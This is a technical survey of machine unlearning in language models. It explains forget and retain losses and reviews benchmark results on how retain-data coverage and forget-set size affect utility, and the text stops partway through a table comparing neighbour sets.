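# Retain data for unlearning large or domain-wide forget sets in language models

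## Forget sets, retain sets and how unlearning uses them

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Part of the demand comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to demand deletion of their data, and copyright holders have sued over the text in training corpora. Safety researchers also use these methods to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

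Most unlearning methods start from the finished model and train it a little further on two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples that represent the knowledge the developer wants to remove. The *retain data* are examples that preserve the model's other behaviour during this training. *Utility* is how well the unlearned model performs on everything it should keep.

The cleanest way to remove the influence of some text is to train the model again without it. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) define exact unlearning as producing a model that behaves identically to one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Because the forget set is left out of training, the retrained model holds no trace of it for an attacker to recover. Nobody has to choose retain data either, because the whole remaining corpus serves as the retain set. But retraining is expensive, since training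 corpora run to trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts). Lee and colleagues also note that the GDPR gives a developer 30 days to honour a request, so two requests a month apart would each require a new training run. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, still describe retraining as conceptually clean and often impractical.

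Retraining also works only if the developer can find every text that carries the target knowledge. Most benchmark designers assume they know where the unwanted knowledge came from, which Klochkov (2025) calls a strong assumption in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*.

Those designers reduce the compute needed by working at a small scale. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models on invented facts. They could then produce a reference model, which an unlearned model should match, by repeating only this short fine-tuning stage without the forget set and none of the original pretraining.

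### The training objective

Without retraining, developers adjust the weights of the existing model to minimise a sum of two terms. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, write it as

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss pushes the target knowledge out, the retain loss penalises change on the retain data, and α sets how much of one the developer will trade for the other. Authors differ on where they put this weight. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, attach a λ to the retain term, while Wang and colleagues attach a λ to the forget term, so a higher λ means more protection in one paper and more forgetting in the other.

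Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in a text, and gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, x is a question or the preceding text, and y is the answer or continuation. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. As the probability goes to zero the loss goes to minus infinity, and Klochkov describes how the gradients explode as the model moves away from its starting point, until the model can collapse. Well before that it loses knowledge outside the target, which is *over-forgetting*.

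Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary next-token training on retain data. Maini and colleagues weight the two terms equally and draw one random retain example for each forget example, so compute is proportional to the size of the forget set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term itself. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it as a drop-in replacement for gradient ascent, derived from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected ones, which are the forget set:

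$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss has a lower bound for any finite β, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which equals that of gradient ascent times a weight that Yang and colleagues give as

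$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the passage becomes improbable. For example, if each token in a 100-token passage has lost about a fifth of its probability, the whole passage is about ten billion times less likely. With β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues used, its weight is then about 0.18. Training therefore has less effect on text that the model has become very unlikely to produce.

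### Three retain losses

NPO limits how hard training pushes the model away from the forget set, but it has no term for the knowledge worth keeping. The retain loss is meant to preserve that knowledge, and it has three common forms.

The first is next-token training on retain text, the same loss that built the model:

$$L_{\text{NT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

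where $D_r$ is the retain data. It rewards the model for predicting the token that actually comes next. Strictly, then, it does more than hold the model still, since it can also teach the model retain text that it did not know well before.

A KL loss compares predictions instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the loss applies it to the original and the current model's predictions over the whole vocabulary:

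$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference is the original model's predictions, whether or not they were correct. At the start of unlearning the two models are identical, so this loss and its gradient are both zero, and it has an effect only once the forget loss has changed the weights. KL divergence is not symmetric. The formula above follows Maini and colleagues and penalises the current model most for lowering the probability of tokens that were likely under the original model. Klochkov puts the current model first, which penalises it most for raising the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the original. The two versions are nearly equal when the models differ only slightly. Both require running a frozen copy of the original model alongside the new one during training.

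The third form works inside the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the numbers that come out of each layer are its hidden states. Li and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the new and old hidden states at one layer, ℓ:

$$L_{\text{HS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r} \big\| h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0) \big\|_2^2$$

Their forget loss acts at the same layer and moves the hidden states for hazardous text in a direction that represents a novice's knowledge. (The version discussed in later papers, RMU, uses a random direction.) They update only layer ℓ and the two layers below it, which saves enough memory to run unlearning on a 34-billion-parameter model. The layers above do not change, so wherever the hidden states at ℓ exactly match the original model's, the predictions match too.

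Lee and colleagues ran gradient ascent and NPO with and without the first two of these losses, on 0.8 million tokens of news. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by how closely its answers overlapped with the correct ones. On questions about the articles to keep, the model scored 55.2 before unlearning and 0 after either gradient ascent or NPO alone, so NPO's fading weight gave no protection by itself in this test. With next-token training on retain articles, the scores were 27.3 for gradient ascent and 40.5 for NPO. With the KL loss, they were 44.8 and 45.4. Adding these losses also weakened forgetting. On questions about the forget articles, the two KL variants still scored 50.2 and 49.0, compared with 33.1 for a retrained model. Klochkov reads the literature as often favouring the KL loss, and these results are consistent with that for utility.

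### Five benchmarks

TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues set three tasks, in which a model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

MUSE has two parts, News and Books. In News, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles and the retain set is 1.6 million. In Books, the forget set is the text of the Harry Potter series and the retain set is half a million tokens from a fan wiki. Lee and colleagues put the books at 1.1 million tokens when they describe the corpus, but at 3.3 million when they compare it with TOFU.

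WMDP measures hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues count 4,157 four-choice questions, of which 1,520 are on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Yang and colleagues use a smaller version with about 1,270 biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions.

*RWKU* (2024) takes 200 famous people as its targets. It has 13,131 test items on what a model should forget about them and 11,379 on neighbouring knowledge that it should keep.

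Unlearning researchers use MMLU, a general exam with no forget set, to measure utility. It covers 57 tasks across the humanities, social sciences, hard sciences and other fields (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Its test portion has about 14,000 four-choice questions (*SafeTuneBed*, 2025).

### Text for training and questions for testing

Authors use "retain set" to mean either the examples in the retain loss or the questions that measure utility after unlearning. WMDP is the standard example of this confusion. Li and colleagues computed the retain loss on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and measured utility on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which grades conversation. But Yang and colleagues write that WMDP's retain set comes from MMLU, and they label their column of MMLU scores "Retain". A reader could easily conclude that the model was trained on MMLU questions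 during unlearning.

How to interpret a score depends on this difference. If a model trains on Wikipedia articles and keeps its MMLU accuracy, training on one kind of text has protected its performance on another. The same accuracy might only show that the model rehearsed the test if it had trained on MMLU questions. In the sections that follow, "retain data" always means training examples, and "retain tests" means the questions used for testing.

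| Benchmark | Retain data in training | Retain tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions and answers on the remaining fictitious authors | Questions on those same authors, on real authors and on world facts |
| MUSE News | BBC articles outside the forget set | Questions about the retain articles |
| MUSE Books | Harry Potter fan wiki | Questions about the wiki |
| WMDP | WikiText | MMLU and MT-Bench |

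In MUSE, the utility score covers the same material that the retain loss trains on. Lee and colleagues also use that score to end the run, stopping at the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which it falls below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never does. A good utility score is weak evidence about arithmetic or law, which neither the retain articles nor the questions were chosen to represent. TOFU's tests on real authors and world facts give broader evidence, because no retain example covers those topics.

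WMDP has the same division on the forget side. Its questions serve only as tests, and its forget sets are biology papers from the PubMed database and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues withheld the questions because they wanted a method that removes a whole field of knowledge using limited samples.

### Many items or a whole domain

A large forget set may have many items or represent a wide field of knowledge, and it can do one without the other. Lee and colleagues enlarged their news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and utility fell as it grew. But the added articles did not define a subject, because the articles had been divided between the forget set and retain set at random. For an article in the forget set, another about the same minister or war may well be in the retain set.

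A domain has no such list. The PubMed papers in the WMDP forget set are only a sample of the domain, and the method should also remove hazardous facts that appear in none of them. It should still spare general biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with the target. Whether the target is a domain therefore doesn't depend on the size of the forget set, since a few papers can represent a whole domain and millions of tokens of news can represent none. MUSE Books is an intermediate case because the model should forget the novels but keep the wiki, and both describe the same fictional world.

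Klochkov also distinguishes unlearning independent pieces of text from unlearning whole topics, and places his own work in the first category. Most experiments on TOFU and MUSE belong there too. These results apply only indirectly to domain-wide unlearning, because retain examples for a list of articles can come from the same pool as the targets, while those for a domain must be chosen to mark where the domain ends.

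### Why retain data are always a sample

In principle, the retain set is the training data minus the forget set. TOFU comes close to this, but even there unlearning uses only part of the retain set. Forgetting two authors leaves 3,960 question-answer pairs, and five epochs with one retain example per forget example draw at most 200 of them.

Outside a benchmark, nobody can list everything a model should retain. Maini and colleagues note how hard it is to establish what a web-scale corpus contains. Much of what a developer wants to keep is also skill, such as doing arithmetic or following instructions, which no single document contains. The retain loss is an average over the supplied text. If that text contains no chemistry, the model can get worse at chemistry without raising the loss, unless its chemistry depends on weights that the supplied text also uses. The *coverage* of retain data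 is the extent to which they represent the kinds of knowledge and skill that unlearning could damage.

Researchers have different ideas about how to choose retain data. Maini and colleagues expect text close in meaning to the forget set to be a good candidate. Li and colleagues collected such text for biology and cybersecurity, but their method did better with retain text clearly unlike the forget set, so they settled on WikiText. Klochkov objects to curating a new retain set for every task. He draws a fresh batch at each training step from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that he can reuse for the next target.

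## Why utility falls as the forget set grows

Retain data are only a sample of the knowledge a model should keep, so they don't protect all of it. On several benchmarks, models lose more utility as the forget set grows, as we would expect if unlearning a larger set damages more kinds of knowledge that the sample misses. But a larger forget set usually also means more training, which itself does damage.

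### Results on MUSE and TOFU

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on MUSE in 2024 and reported utility losses of 24.2% to 100%, relative to a model retrained without the forget set. Their results table also contains smaller losses, such as 17.4% for NPO with a KL retain loss on News. Task vectors, a method that overfits a copy of the model to the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change in weights, gained 1.5% on News, but only because it forgot nothing. Its score on questions about the forget articles rose from 63.9 to 66.2. On Books, every variant of gradient ascent and NPO lost at least 40%.

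"MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models" measured utility at four sizes of the News forget set, from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility was lowest at the largest size for gradient ascent, NPO and their variants with retain losses. The paper also split the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and unlearned them one after another. Utility tended to fall with each request, so dividing a large job into small ones did not avoid the loss. The paper reports both results only as plotted curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

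*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports results for TOFU's three forget-set sizes. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, and the model scores about 0.62 before unlearning. A harmonic mean falls to zero if any one of its scores does, so zero utility doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost every ability. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with a reference model's, and the paper counts anything above 0.1 as successful forgetting.

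| Method | Utility, 1% | Utility, 5% | Utility, 10% | Forget quality, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.606 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 10⁻²² |
| KL minimisation | 0.505 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 10⁻³² |
| Gradient difference | 0.605 | 0.302 | 0.587 | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Preference optimisation | 0.624 | 0.445 | 0.536 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| NPO | 0.462 | 0.231 | 0.230 | 0.029 |
| FLAT | 0.615 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.084 |
| UNLEARN | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.257 |

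With gradient ascent, the model kept nearly all its utility when it had to forget two authors and none when it had to forget ten. KL minimisation adds a KL-based retain loss, but utility still collapsed at ten authors, so having a retain loss was not enough. With NPO, utility fell by half between the 1% and 5% forget sets and almost no further at 10%.

Lizzo and Heck write that unlearning gets steadily harder as the forget set grows, but the utility scores do not fall steadily. Gradient difference and preference optimisation both had higher utility at 10% than at 5%. The table has no error bars, so some of this increase may be noise from single runs. Gradient difference kept its utility at 10%, but its low forget quality suggests that it did not forget much.

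### More epochs and more authors

In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2025) studied a setting in which different parties hold the forget data and the retain data. Each party trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, and a server merges the adapters. On TOFU, they trained the unlearning adapters by gradient ascent on forget data alone. Two tables in their appendix separate effects that the experiments on forget set size combine.

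In one comparison, the forget set stays the same and only the number of epochs changes. All scores except MMLU measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces.

| Test | After epoch 1 | After epoch 3 | After epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget authors | 91.54 | 71.03 | 55.10 |
| Other fictional authors | 89.93 | 83.33 | 66.08 |
| Real authors | 71.20 | 63.85 | 58.35 |
| World facts | 81.94 | 81.65 | 79.94 |
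| MMLU | 58.89 | 57.57 | 54.44 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly affects knowledge close in meaning to the target, and describe the scores on real authors and world facts as relatively stable. The score on world facts fits that description, since it fell by 2 points. The score on real authors fits less well, since it fell by almost 13 points, about half as much as the score on the other fictional authors. The loss seems to grow with the questions' similarity to the forget set.

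Forgetting also did more damage to similar knowledge as the run went on. Between epochs 1 and 3, the score on the forget authors fell by about 21 points and the score on the other fictional authors fell by 7. Over the last two epochs, the forget score fell by another 16 points and the score on the other authors fell by 17.

Their other table compares forget sets of 5% and 25% of TOFU, which had similar forget scores of 69.95 and 71.23. The score on the remaining fictional authors was 82.06 for the smaller set and 72.34 for the larger. Because the amount of forgetting was almost equal, this is better evidence than the MUSE curves that size itself lowers utility. The drop was mostly limited to the fictional authors, though. With the larger forget set, MMLU was 1.2 points lower, while real authors and world facts scored about 3 and 4 points higher. Zhong and colleagues take the table as a sign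 that larger forget sets weaken unrelated and general knowledge, but only the small MMLU difference supports that.

### Methods with stable utility

In the TOFU table, FLAT and UNLEARN stayed within about 0.02 of the starting utility at every forget-set size. FLAT, which trains only on forget data, never reached the 0.1 threshold for forget quality, while UNLEARN passed it at all three sizes. UNLEARN looks for a small set of directions in the weights that carry the forget task, separates out the part that other tasks share, and removes the rest. Lizzo and Heck tested their own method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Even 10% of TOFU covers only twenty invented people, so stable utility at that size is weak evidence about unlearning a whole domain.

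Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, avoid changing the large model at all. They fine-tune two small models, one on the forget set and one on retain data, and correct the large model's predictions as it writes:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + c\,(z_{\text{retain}} - z_{\text{forget}})$$

where each z is a list of raw scores for the possible next tokens and c is a constant. If both small models find a token equally likely, the correction is zero. If only the one trained on the forget set favours it, the token becomes less likely. The small models also run for every token, so correcting a 7-billion-parameter model with two of 1.3 billion parameters adds about 37% to the cost of generating text.

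Merchant and Levy report strong results on MUSE's scaling test, again as a plot. In a separate experiment, they made a 27-billion-parameter model forget 21 company takeovers, and its MMLU score fell from 77.94 to 77.58. The score was 75.09 with a variant that blocks the 250 tokens on which the small models disagree most, so utility can suffer even when no weight in the large model changes. The knowledge also stays in those weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the correction. This matters more for hazardous knowledge than for financial forecasting, the use Merchant and Levy had in mind.

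### What else changes with size

At a fixed number of epochs, a larger forget set means more updates. Lee and colleagues process 65,536 tokens per update, so an epoch takes about 12 updates with 0.8 million tokens and 50 with 3.3 million. Because they stop runs only at the end of an epoch, a run on the largest set makes about four times as many updates before it can stop. The epoch table from Zhong and colleagues shows that extra training can damage utility even when the forget set stays the same size.

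Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, criticise fixed training budgets for this reason. Their method checks whether the original next token at each position in the forget text is still clearly more likely than the model's top alternatives, and stops training once this is true at only a small share of positions. This ties the amount of training to the amount of forgetting, which makes comparisons between forget set sizes fairer. Di Gennaro and colleagues also found that, across one family of models, larger models kept more utility after unlearning while forgetting about as much, so results from different model sizes should not be plotted on one curve.

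A stopping rule based on average forgetting can still overtrain part of the forget set. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) applied gradient ascent to 32 memorised passages until the model predicted on average at most 33% of their tokens correctly, roughly the rate for text it had never seen. Five passages were still above 60%, while eight were below 10%. They suspect that pushing some passages so low also hurts utility, because the model unlearns common phrases it needs for other text. They propose applying gradient ascent only to the passages that remain above a limit. A larger forget set has more room for such differences between passages, although their example does not test that.

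The ratio of retain data to forget data also falls as the forget set grows. Lee and colleagues list one set of 1.6 million tokens for the retain loss, which comes from the same news source as the articles behind the utility questions but contains different articles. This set provides two retain tokens for every forget token at the smallest forget set size and about one for every two at the largest. A developer can still pair each forget batch with an equal retain batch, but the retain articles then repeat, so the retain data doesn't become more varied as the forget set grows.

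In TOFU, the retain set shrinks as the forget set grows because a fixed list of authors is split between them. The retain set has 3,960 question-answer pairs when the forget set is 1% of the data, 3,600 at 10%, and 3,000 at 25%. The shrinkage probably has little effect up to 10%, since unlearning uses only part of the retain set. It matters more at 25%, where there are three retain pairs for each forget pair, compared with 99 at 1%.

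TOFU's forget quality has a problem of its own, because a statistical test detects the same difference more easily with more questions. The original model, before any unlearning, scores 0.001 at 1%, 10⁻¹⁵ at 5% and 10⁻²¹ at 10%. Part of the apparent decline in forgetting at larger sizes therefore comes from the test. (These scores also show that the reference must be a model that never saw the forget set, although Lizzo and Heck describe it as the original model. The original would match itself.)

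An experiment to isolate the effect of forget set size would vary only that size, holding constant the depth of forgetting and the variety of retain data per forget example. The comparison of 5% with 25% comes closest to this, and it suggests that some of the utility loss would remain.

### An illustration with three weights

A small linear example, not meant to model any real network, shows how a larger forget set could reduce utility without any of these confounds. Suppose a model has three weights, and each piece of knowledge is a vector of three numbers. The model's score on a piece of knowledge is the dot product of its vector and the weights. When the weights change by Δ, the score for a vector *a* changes by *a* · Δ.

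Let the forget vector be (1,1,0), a neighbouring fact (0,1,0) and a generic skill (0,0,1). The neighbour could share the target's subject, or only its sentence structure. A step of −0.5 along the forget vector moves the weights by (−0.5, −0.5, 0). This lowers the forget score by 1.0 and the neighbour's score by 0.5, and leaves the generic skill's score unchanged. If the retain data contained only the generic skill, the retain loss would not rise, so training on it would not correct the damage to the neighbour.

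If the retain data includes the neighbour and we allow only steps that leave its score fixed, the part of the forget vector that remains available is (1,0,0). A step of −1.0 in that direction lowers the forget score by 1.0 and leaves the neighbour and the generic skill unchanged, so in this case the right retain example removes the damage completely.

Adding a second forget vector, (0,1,1), makes the sum of the two (1,2,1). A step of −⅓ along this sum lowers each target by 1.0.

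| Step | First target | Second target | Neighbour | Generic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 along (1,1,0) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −⅓ along (1,2,1) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| −1.0 along (1,0,0) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first target is forgotten equally in every row. With both targets, the neighbour loses more than with one, and the generic skill also loses something. In general, a step that combines *k* independent targets can spare a piece of knowledge only if that knowledge is at right angles to all *k*. Each new independent target removes one dimension from this safe region, so a larger forget set needs retain data with wider coverage.

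But wider coverage has a limit. The second target is the sum of the neighbour and the generic skill: (0,1,1) = (0,1,0) + (0,0,1). If training holds both of those scores fixed, their sum cannot move either, and the model cannot forget the second target at all. To state this for any number of retain vectors, put them in the columns of a matrix *R*, leaving out any that the others can produce. The part of a forget vector *f* that training can still use is

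$$f_\perp = f - R\,(R^\top R)^{-1} R^\top f$$

If $f_\perp$ is zero, full coverage makes forgetting impossible. If $f_\perp$ is short but not zero, forgetting is possible, but lowering the score by 1.0 takes a step of length $1/\|f_\perp\|$, which can be very long.

Actual retain losses are penalties, so they do not hold any score exactly fixed. On the second target, training would produce some forgetting and some damage to both kept vectors. Real models also have far more than three dimensions, and a target rarely lies exactly within the span of the retain data. Their behaviour is roughly linear only for small changes in the weights, so a very long step could damage knowledge that is safe in the picture.

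### Evidence from real models

Zhong and colleagues measured the angles between adapters, which are vectors of weight changes. Unlearning adapters for unrelated subjects were nearly at right angles to each other, while those for different parts of the same subject pointed in similar directions. On TOFU, adapters that learned to retain some fictional authors pointed in partly opposite directions to adapters that unlearned others, as expected from the example of a target and its neighbours.

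They also split the WMDP cybersecurity forget set at random into three parts, trained one adapter on each, and tried different ways of combining the adapters. Averaging the three cut the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.5% and left MMLU at 58.7%, about where it started. Adding them instead reduced MMLU to 23.9% and accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 25.0%, which is chance level for four-choice questions. Both methods used the same forget data, but the sum moved the weights three times as far along a shared direction, enough to ruin abilities well outside the target.

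Adding adapters for different subjects did much less harm. Summing one merged adapter each for biology, cybersecurity and a Harry Potter novel left MMLU at 57.3%, compared with 58.2% before unlearning. So a wider forget set need not reduce utility much more, provided its parts have little in common and no single update is too large.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides a more controlled test of overlap. Knowledge is entangled when different subjects share structure inside the network. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, which made it hard to isolate entanglement in the model. This study varied the model and kept the data and methods fixed.

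Six models of 254 million parameters were trained on English Wikipedia. The forget domain was biology, about 3.7% of the training tokens. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units were set aside. During one phase of training, biology articles updated only this subnetwork. The subnetwork was switched off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to handle them without it. The phase covered the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

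Three measures of the distance between hidden states confirmed that a longer phase separated biology from the rest more, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on every model, with four to six settings each and five random seeds. To compare the models at the same amount of forgetting, they measured how much each model's loss on retain text had risen when its loss on biology text had risen by 0.4.

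| Method | How it unlearns | Retain cost in the least entangled models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Gradient ascent, stronger on tokens that the model predicts confidently | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Moves the hidden states for forget text in a random direction | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Moves the weights away from the original while training on retain text | About 1.3 times lower |

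All three results go in the direction the linear example predicts, but they are not equally strong. Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest one, since the models fall into the same two groups by drop in retain performance as they do by entanglement. For weight divergence regularisation, the standard errors overlap. Entanglement may have made less difference there because the method has no forget term, but the experiment does not test this. With RMU, the fourfold difference is in a very small drop in retain performance, about a hundredth of the drop with weight divergence regularisation, and the model with a 20% phase did as well as the least entangled ones.

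Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. They also used small models and unlearned the same biology articles from each one. The study therefore supports the link between overlap and damage, but it does not show that larger forget sets overlap with more of what a model should keep. It also does not test whether full coverage can block forgetting.

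Unlearning damaged related knowledge that the retain data left out. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, which were in neither the forget set nor the retain data, were damaged more than the retain text. With weighted gradient ascent, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on these articles as the least entangled models. Weight divergence regularisation ranked the models in the same order, but their error ranges overlapped, and with RMU there was no clear order.

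## Which neighbouring knowledge is damaged, and which examples protect it

Retain data work best when they cover the knowledge that unlearning would otherwise damage, so a developer has to predict what that knowledge will be. The results so far suggest that it is mostly knowledge close to the target. A question may be close because it concerns the same subject or a person linked to the target, or only because it shares the target's wording. A *neighbour set* is a group of kept examples that resemble the forget set in one of these ways. Two studies have compared neighbour sets directly, and their results conflict on which kind of closeness matters most.

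### Domain, entity and syntactic neighbours

Chang and Lee (2025) made a model forget famous people and measured the damage to three neighbour sets (*Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*). If J. K. Rowling is a target, for example, the forget set might include a question about when she was born.

| Neighbour set | What it shares with the forget set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The target's profession | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? |
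| Entity | A close link to the target | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? |
| Syntactic | The form of the question | When was Nelson Mandela born? |

Earlier researchers expected unlearning to damage the first two sets most. *Opt-Out* (2024) used entity neighbours as retain data because its authors doubted that general text would separate a person from related information. For each target, they chose ten people whose Wikipedia pages linked to the target's page and were linked from it. Chang and Lee use nearly the same rule. Names for these sets vary between papers. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) calls entity neighbours "direct" and domain neighbours "indirect".

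To build the syntactic set, Chang and Lee first had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations and titles with a placeholder. They then compared the masked questions by Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(s_1', s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|, |s_2'|)}$$

where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions. The questions about Rowling and Mandela both become "When was {X} born?", so their similarity is 1. Changing "When" to "Where" takes two edits in a string of 19 characters, which gives a similarity of about 0.89.

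Chang and Lee treat questions as similar if their similarity score is 0.75 or above and as different if it is 0.4 or below. By this rule, a question about a birthplace is similar to one about a birthday, although they ask for different facts. The domain and entity sets contain only questions that score 0.4 or below, so shared wording cannot explain damage to these sets.

The syntactic questions use forms shared by at least three forget questions, filled in with people who appear in no other set. Only questions the model could already answer were kept, which left 212. The other sets contain 150 domain questions, 182 entity questions and 150 forget questions about ten people.

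### How much each set lost

Chang and Lee first tested four methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retain data. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, and two that teach the model to refuse. IDK fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know", and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer.

Chang and Lee measured utility as the average of four scores between 0 and 1: word overlap with the correct answer, similarity in meaning to the original model's output, the probability of the correct answer, and whether the output follows logically from that answer. Forget efficacy uses the same scores on the forget set, evidently inverted, since a higher value means more forgetting. The original model had a forget efficacy of 0.30. They adjusted the learning rate and number of epochs until each method reached 0.65 to 0.75, so that no method looked harmless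 just because it had forgotten little.

The three sets started from different utility scores, so Chang and Lee report the relative utility drop:

$$\text{RUD} = \frac{MU_{\text{after}} - MU_{\text{before}}}{MU_{\text{before}}} \times 100$$

where MU is utility. The value is negative when utility falls. The table gives the size of the fall, calculated from the utility scores in their appendix.

| Method | Domain | Entity | Syntactic |
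|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.9% | 42.3% | 51.3% |
| NPO | 42.8% | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| IDK | 73.9% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| DPO | 70.0% | 76.0% | 82.5% |

Syntactic neighbours lost the most utility with every method, 3.5 to 9 points more than the next worst-affected set. They also lost the most when Chang and Lee changed the training settings. But the difference is modest compared with the overall damage, since every set lost more than 40% of its utility.

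Entity neighbours lost about as much as domain neighbours with three of the methods, so close links to the target made little difference. *PrivUn* (2026) reports a similar result for personal data, where forgetting spread to related records through the model's shared representations rather than along explicit links such as social networks.

Chang and Lee report the same ranking on TOFU, but the scores in their appendix do not support it. Domain neighbours lost more than similarly worded questions with gradient ascent (42% against 35%), IDK (71% against 64%) and DPO (55% against 42%), and the two sets tied at 61% with NPO. Each set had only 34 questions. The claim that similar wording matters more than a shared domain therefore depends on the experiment with real people.

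### Wording or type of fact?

Chang and Lee's ten targets were all people, but questions about people lost less utility than questions of similar form about companies, products, creative works or fictional characters. With gradient ascent, the loss was 51% for questions about people and between 79% and 84% for the other four categories. This suggests that similarity of subject did not cause most of the damage.

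Some of these scores look like copying errors. Gradient ascent and NPO have scores identical to three decimal places in all four non-human categories. DPO's score on people is 0.721 here but 0.135 elsewhere in the paper, and 0.721 is also DPO's forget efficacy. The direction of the result may be right, but it needs replication.

Chang and Lee also reworded each question in three ways. Similarly worded neighbours still lost more than differently worded ones (56% versus 49% with gradient ascent). If the damage depended on the exact words, rewording should have removed the difference. One explanation is that a question's form usually determines what kind of fact it asks for. "When was X born?" always asks for a date of birth, so unlearning may have damaged the recall of birth dates in general.

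The difference in starting scores could also explain why the syntactic group had the larger relative drop. After gradient ascent, both groups of reworded questions had a utility of about 0.31, but the syntactic group began at 0.70 and the other group at 0.62. This explanation doesn't apply to the main experiment, where the syntactic set began highest and ended lowest.

Measurements inside models make it plausible that wording matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied how unlearned knowledge returns after further training. With gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, examples worded like the target had hidden states and gradients closer to the target's than examples on the same topic did. Unlearning also suppressed the stock phrases that recur across forget answers more than it suppressed keywords such as an author's name. This could hurt any kept answer that uses those phrases.

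*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that retain examples whose representations were closer to those of the forget set lost more word overlap with the original model's answers. Together, these two papers suggest that similar wording leads to damage because the network represents similarly worded questions in similar ways, but neither tested this full explanation in one experiment.

### Training on each neighbour set

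Chang and Lee next used each set as retain data and tested the model on all three. They ran every combination with ordinary next-token training and with a KL retain loss. The table gives the average relative drop (lower is better) across the four unlearning methods, again calculated from their scores.

| Retain data | Retain loss | Domain test | Entity test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
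| None | None | 57% | 58% | 66% |
| Domain | Next-token | 55% | 57% | 62% |
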